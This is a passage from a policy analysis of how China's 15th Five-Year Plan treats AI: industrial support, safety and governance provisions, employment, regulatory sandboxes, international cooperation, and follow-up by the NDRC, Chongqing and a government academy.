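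Schaefer is less convincing on chips. The drafters list integrated circuits first among the fields that qualify for extraordinary measures, so they evidently disagree with Schaefer's view that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. Triolo's account covers both halves of the policy, arguing that China is trying to strengthen everything around computing at once, including chips, software, data and applications, so that no single foreign supplier can hold it back.

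Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management looks at how this affects companies. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Zhipu, a model developer, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final. In Sun's account, the Outline confirmed incentives that firms were already following. Sun worries that the subsidies may favour technology that turns out to be second-rate.

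On the related problem of how to tell whether the policy has worked, Arcesati suggests measuring productivity per worker in each industry instead of counting robots, which would show little. The Outline has an indicator for labour productivity, which planners expect to grow faster than GDP, but it covers the whole economy and cannot separate the effect of AI from other factors.

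## AI safety and governance in the plan, and its implementation to December 2026

Most of the Outline's rules for AI are in one paragraph of Chapter 14, the last chapter in the part on digital China. The paragraph's stated aim is to promote and regulate AI together, in a "beneficial, safe and fair" environment. The previous plan, from 2021, only briefly mentioned faster innovation in AI safety technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Chinese word for "safety" in these passages, *anquan*, also means security, so the same phrase can cover an unreliable model, a hacked model and a model that produces banned content.

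### What the rules mean in practice

Some of these rules already apply to Chinese companies. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since 2023, generative AI services with similar reach have also needed a security assessment. The plan calls for strengthening both systems, along with "transparency management". It does not define that term, which presumably covers what companies must disclose about their algorithms.

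They also want better laws, policies, usage standards and ethical guidelines for AI. That could mean one comprehensive AI law or many small changes to existing ones.

Managing risk throughout an AI system's life would be a bigger change. Regulators and companies would have to look for problems from design and training to everyday use, instead of relying mainly on checks before launch. The drafters pair this with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but do not say what would trigger a warning, which ministry would respond, or whether it could order a company to withdraw a model.

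The day before the legislature approved the plan, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in the People's Daily that several departments run a joint mechanism for AI emergencies and hold regular drills. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated his article in *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026).

The verbs in the Chinese text are a rough guide to how far along each item is.

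| Provision | Verb | What the verb suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, policies and ethical guidelines | 完善, "improve" | Some exist already |
| Algorithm registration, transparency, security assessment | 健全, "strengthen" | The systems exist |
| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | 健全, "strengthen" | At least parts exist |
| Whole-life risk management | 推动建立, "promote the establishment of" | A system still to be built |
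| Ownership of AI output; duties of developers, operators and users | 探索建立, "explore establishing" | No settled rule yet |

Officials use 健全 loosely, so the table is limited evidence. But it suggests that the drafters saw whole-life risk management as new and were least sure about ownership and liability. For example, the plan does not specify whether the hospital or the developer should pay when a hospital relies on a faulty diagnostic model.

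Other provisions related to safety are scattered through the plan. The system for evaluating what models can do appears among measures to promote innovation, so its main purpose may be to compare products, although the same tests could reveal dangerous abilities. Officials are supposed to introduce large models into government work safely and cautiously. The same section also describes AI as a security tool that can improve monitoring and command. In EUCLERA's translation, the box on AI+ mentions exploring safe governance systems for "natural persons, digital persons, and intelligent robots", but does not explain what a digital person is.

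### The risks it names and leaves out

The paragraph calls on the authorities to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The list ends with a word meaning "and so on", so it is open-ended. All three dangers are things that people do with AI. The paragraph does not mention the loss of human control over AI systems, or the use of AI in cyberattacks or to make weapons.

The main text of the plan's part on national security never mentions AI, although it calls for strict supervision of biotechnology. The part on defence calls for the army to build up unmanned and intelligent combat forces faster, without setting any limits.

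The omitted risks were raised during the same annual session, when three delegates to the legislature and its advisory body warned about AI and cybersecurity. One of them, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, cautioned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities could escape human control. Two of the three come from cybersecurity companies and all three recommended AI-based defences, so commercial interest may have influenced their warnings. But the industry minister also told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people", as Concordia AI reports.

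Concordia AI considers it sensible for a five-year document to favour general mechanisms over specific risks. This view has some merit, since a list of dangers written in 2026 could look dated well before 2030. However, the drafters did name three risks, all of which Chinese regulators already police. A ministry can still work on loss of control under the heading of whole-life risk management, but it will have to argue that the heading covers it.

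### Where the wording came from

In April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI, one of its regular meetings to examine a single subject. Concordia AI finds that the Outline's language on whole-life risk management, monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely mirrors Xi Jinping's remarks there. The session was six months before the Party adopted the Recommendations and almost a year before the legislature approved the Outline.

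This makes it hard to credit the Academy with the passage. Once Xi had used these phrases, an official drafting the Outline had every reason to repeat them and didn't need a study to find them. An Academy paper from late 2025 that contains the same wording may simply be quoting Xi. A paper from before April 2025 would be much stronger evidence of the Academy's influence, as would one that worked out a detail missing from Xi's remarks, such as how to divide liability. The one research question known to be directly about AI concerned commercial uses and left out risks, which also suggests that the Academy didn't supply the safety language through that channel.

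Concordia AI finds evidence both for and against the view that the plan marks a real rise in attention to safety. Safety and governance appear in several sections, in surprising detail for a document that is mainly about the economy. The government's 2026 work report, which the premier delivered at the same session, also called for "improving AI governance", the first such language in a work report. But much of the plan's safety and governance content consolidates existing systems, and Concordia AI sees no sharp break from the policy of 2024 and 2025.

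The plan's AI safety rules are better described as a consolidation of existing ones. The paragraph in Chapter 14 sets no deadlines and makes no ministry responsible for any of its items, and the main goals in Chapter 3 include no measure of AI safety. But AI safety now has a higher standing in national planning. Sector plans and central funding follow the national plan, so an official who wants to build an AI monitoring system can now cite a sentence in it, which was much harder under the previous plan.

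### Jobs

The plan has more mechanisms for dealing with unemployment than for any other harm that AI might cause, though most were not designed for AI. Only two sentences in the main text explicitly link AI to employment. Chapter 41 promises a comprehensive response to the effects of AI and other new technologies on jobs, and Chapter 13 calls for strengthening AI's ability to create jobs.

The general measures in Chapter 41 would also apply. Officials are supposed to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, watch for signs of mass unemployment, and pay training subsidies directly to companies and trainees. The goal is to keep the surveyed urban unemployment rate below 5.5 percent. Employers remain free to replace staff with AI, although the plan calls for action against illegal dismissals.

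Concordia AI expects employment to be a recurring theme until 2030, and notes that China announced early in 2026 that it was developing a separate policy document on AI and jobs. According to the business news outlet Yicai, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said in July that AI should create new jobs and help people in existing ones. Wang also said it should be used first for work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or heavy.

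Automating jobs in this order would be popular, but companies may not follow it. Language models are better suited to office work than to cleaning tanks or carrying bricks. The translator of Miao Wei's article makes a similar objection. Miao compares AI to earlier waves of technology and is fairly relaxed about employment, though he also calls for stronger social security and retraining. The translator doubts the comparison because AI also threatens jobs that are neither dirty nor dangerous.

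### Sandboxes and triggers

Chapter 5 of the plan, on emerging and future industries, proposes exploring "sandbox" and "trigger-based" regulation but defines neither term. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains both in the DigiChina forum.

Under trigger-based regulation, companies can go ahead with a new technology, and regulators step in when a concrete risk emerges. Zhang writes that this tolerance was central to the early growth of China's internet economy and that regulators now take a similar approach to generative AI. But Zhang argues that regulation can swing sharply under this approach, which scares investors and entrepreneurs.

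A sandbox is for technologies that cannot get started unless the state acts first. Zhang's main example is driverless cars, because traffic law assumes a driver. Regulators open a limited zone for trials and use it to work out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. Zhang argues that this helps explain why robotaxis have reached more than 20 Chinese cities, while the United States has so far permitted commercial service in only six.

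Trigger-based regulation works well for harms that start small and that regulators can reverse, but poorly for a failure that does most of its damage at once. It is also hard to reconcile with the early-warning system in Chapter 14, unless a warning sign counts as a trigger. The drafters leave open whether it does, and how cautious the policy is will depend heavily on that choice.

It is also unclear how far the two methods apply to general-purpose AI. The same section of Chapter 5 lists biomedicine, intelligent driving and low-altitude aviation as fields for new legislation, but not AI models. However, Miao wants a sandbox for AI products, and by June Yicai was describing both methods as part of AI policy.

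### International governance

The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for an AI governance framework with broad international participation and commits China to helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Chapter 24 adds that China should put forward its own proposals for international rules on AI. Concordia AI sees no significant shift here from China's earlier preference for broad multilateral arrangements.

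The most concrete item is the call in the AI+ box for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The box also encourages countries to develop regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical guidelines together. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that 38 countries had joined the organisation as founding members by 3 November 2026 and that China was working to get it running.

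Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, told China Daily that the organisation aims to promote inclusive innovation and narrow the gap between countries, as well as address risks. Lu thinks lasting results will require sustained practical cooperation in addition to broad agreement on principles. A large membership may make this harder, since countries without AI developers will probably care more about access to models than about how to test them.

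### The NDRC's statements from March to November

On 5 March, while the legislature was considering the Outline, the NDRC presented its annual report on the economy, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). According to Concordia AI, the report called for progress on AI legislation and for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". The previous year's report only briefly mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

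AI adoption was well under way before the ministry had the safety framework it was calling for, which helps explain the hurry. According to the report's figures for 2025, large models had more than 600 million users in China, and daily use had grown about thirtyfold in a year. The government had also issued ten documents on introducing AI into particular fields, alongside the main AI+ document.

Legislators committed to less than the ministry did. In its report, the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. The wording was almost the same as the year before, except that AI now had a separate sentence. The justice minister pledged to speed up both research and legislation. In March, Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive AI law did not appear imminent. It thought lawmakers were more likely to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws,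 as they did when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

The ministry was still speaking of faster legislation on 7 July, when Wang set out five lines of work on AI for the plan period at a press conference in Shanghai. They were innovation, applications, cooperation across the industry, international openness and safety. On safety, Wang listed the same three dangers as the Outline and said the government would ensure that AI is "used by humanity and controlled by humanity", according to Yicai.

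That goes further than Chapter 14, which has nothing on human control. It also aligns the NDRC with what the industry minister said in March. However, Wang's remarks, as Yicai summarised them, did not include a test, a threshold or an agency for deciding whether a system is under control. For now, human control is a principle that officials repeat, though a later rule could specify what it requires.

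The NDRC's news conference on 3 November focused on applications. Wang talked about more than 10,000 advanced smart factories and national bases for piloting AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. China Daily mentioned governance only in connection with international cooperation, though its report may have left things out.

One speaker, Yang Chao, a researcher at the Development Research Center, gave a commercial reason to care about safety. He said the main obstacles to using AI widely in manufacturing were strict data and reliability requirements, varied production conditions and cost, more than the limits of large models. If Yang is right, factories will demand some kinds of testing whether or not regulators do, but they will have much less reason to pay for protection against harms to other people.

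### Chongqing's version

Local plans show how officials turn the national wording into tasks. On 31 July, Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people in south-western China, issued its AI plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).

Of the plan's 13 indicators, the 11 for development, such as computing power and the number of AI companies, are "anticipatory". Only the two on safety are binding. By 2030, illegal information should make up no more than 5 percent of training data, and at least 90 percent of what models generate should pass an overall quality check.

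The targets are modest, though they appear to reverse the usual priorities. The city could meet its goal even if one output in ten failed. The plan gives no starting value for either indicator and does not explain how to measure them. According to a note under the table, all the indicators serve only as guidance and policy reference, so it is unclear what "binding" means here. Both targets concern content, so neither would cover harmful actions by an AI agent.

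The chapter on safety is more ambitious. Officials would sort uses of AI by setting and level of risk. The riskiest would face strict entry requirements and continuous supervision, and the rest would get lighter oversight. New rules could come with an observation period. The city also wants a sandbox, routine checks on chips and open-source models, and work on hallucinations, contaminated training data and algorithmic discrimination. It promises a mechanism for responding to AI's effects on jobs and, elsewhere, a platform to predict the risk of unemployment.

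Chongqing's planners come much closer than the Outline to addressing the problem of controlling AI. They propose exploring limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, and their research priorities include interpretability and "value alignment", or getting a model to act on human values. They also want a "circuit breaker" and "one-click control" as part of a cybersecurity system, so these may be meant more for stopping an attack on a network than for shutting down a misbehaving model.

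The same plan supports research on agents that learn and evolve on their own, and aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. The city is therefore trying to build highly autonomous systems and ways to restrain them at the same time. It has numerical targets for computing power and adoption, but none for the restraints. The plan shows that the national text leaves local officials room to go further on safety, though one city's plan cannot show what the rest of the country is doing.

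### The Academy explains the plan

After the legislature adopted the Outline, the Academy's president, Huang, took on explaining it to the public. On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's website published an article by Huang about the "intelligent economy", the official term for an economy whose production and services are driven by AI. The credits list Huang as one of the feature's two planners, so Huang helped shape its presentation as well as its argument.

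Huang traces how official language on AI+ has become stronger since 2024, from "carry out" to "fully implement", and argues that AI is now building a new form of economy instead of just assisting the old one. Huang cites a factory where welding robots with cameras correct their own position, a loader comes off the production line every five minutes, and production time has halved. Huang also cites orchards where sensors monitor the condition of each tree.

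Huang mentions governance once, quoting the Politburo's April 2026 call to develop the intelligent economy and "improve AI governance". Huang does not say what this would involve or discuss how the automated factories affect the people who used to work in them. This account of the plan is selective, since the Outline includes a chapter on rules and a promise to deal with AI's effects on jobs. However, like Huang's other public appearances, this one is a poor guide to the Academy's private advice.

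Huang and Chongqing's planners differ most clearly on agents. Huang presents agents' ability to make decisions and carry them out automatically as one of the things that distinguish the new economy. Chongqing's planners also want this ability, but they have started to consider what limits it should have.
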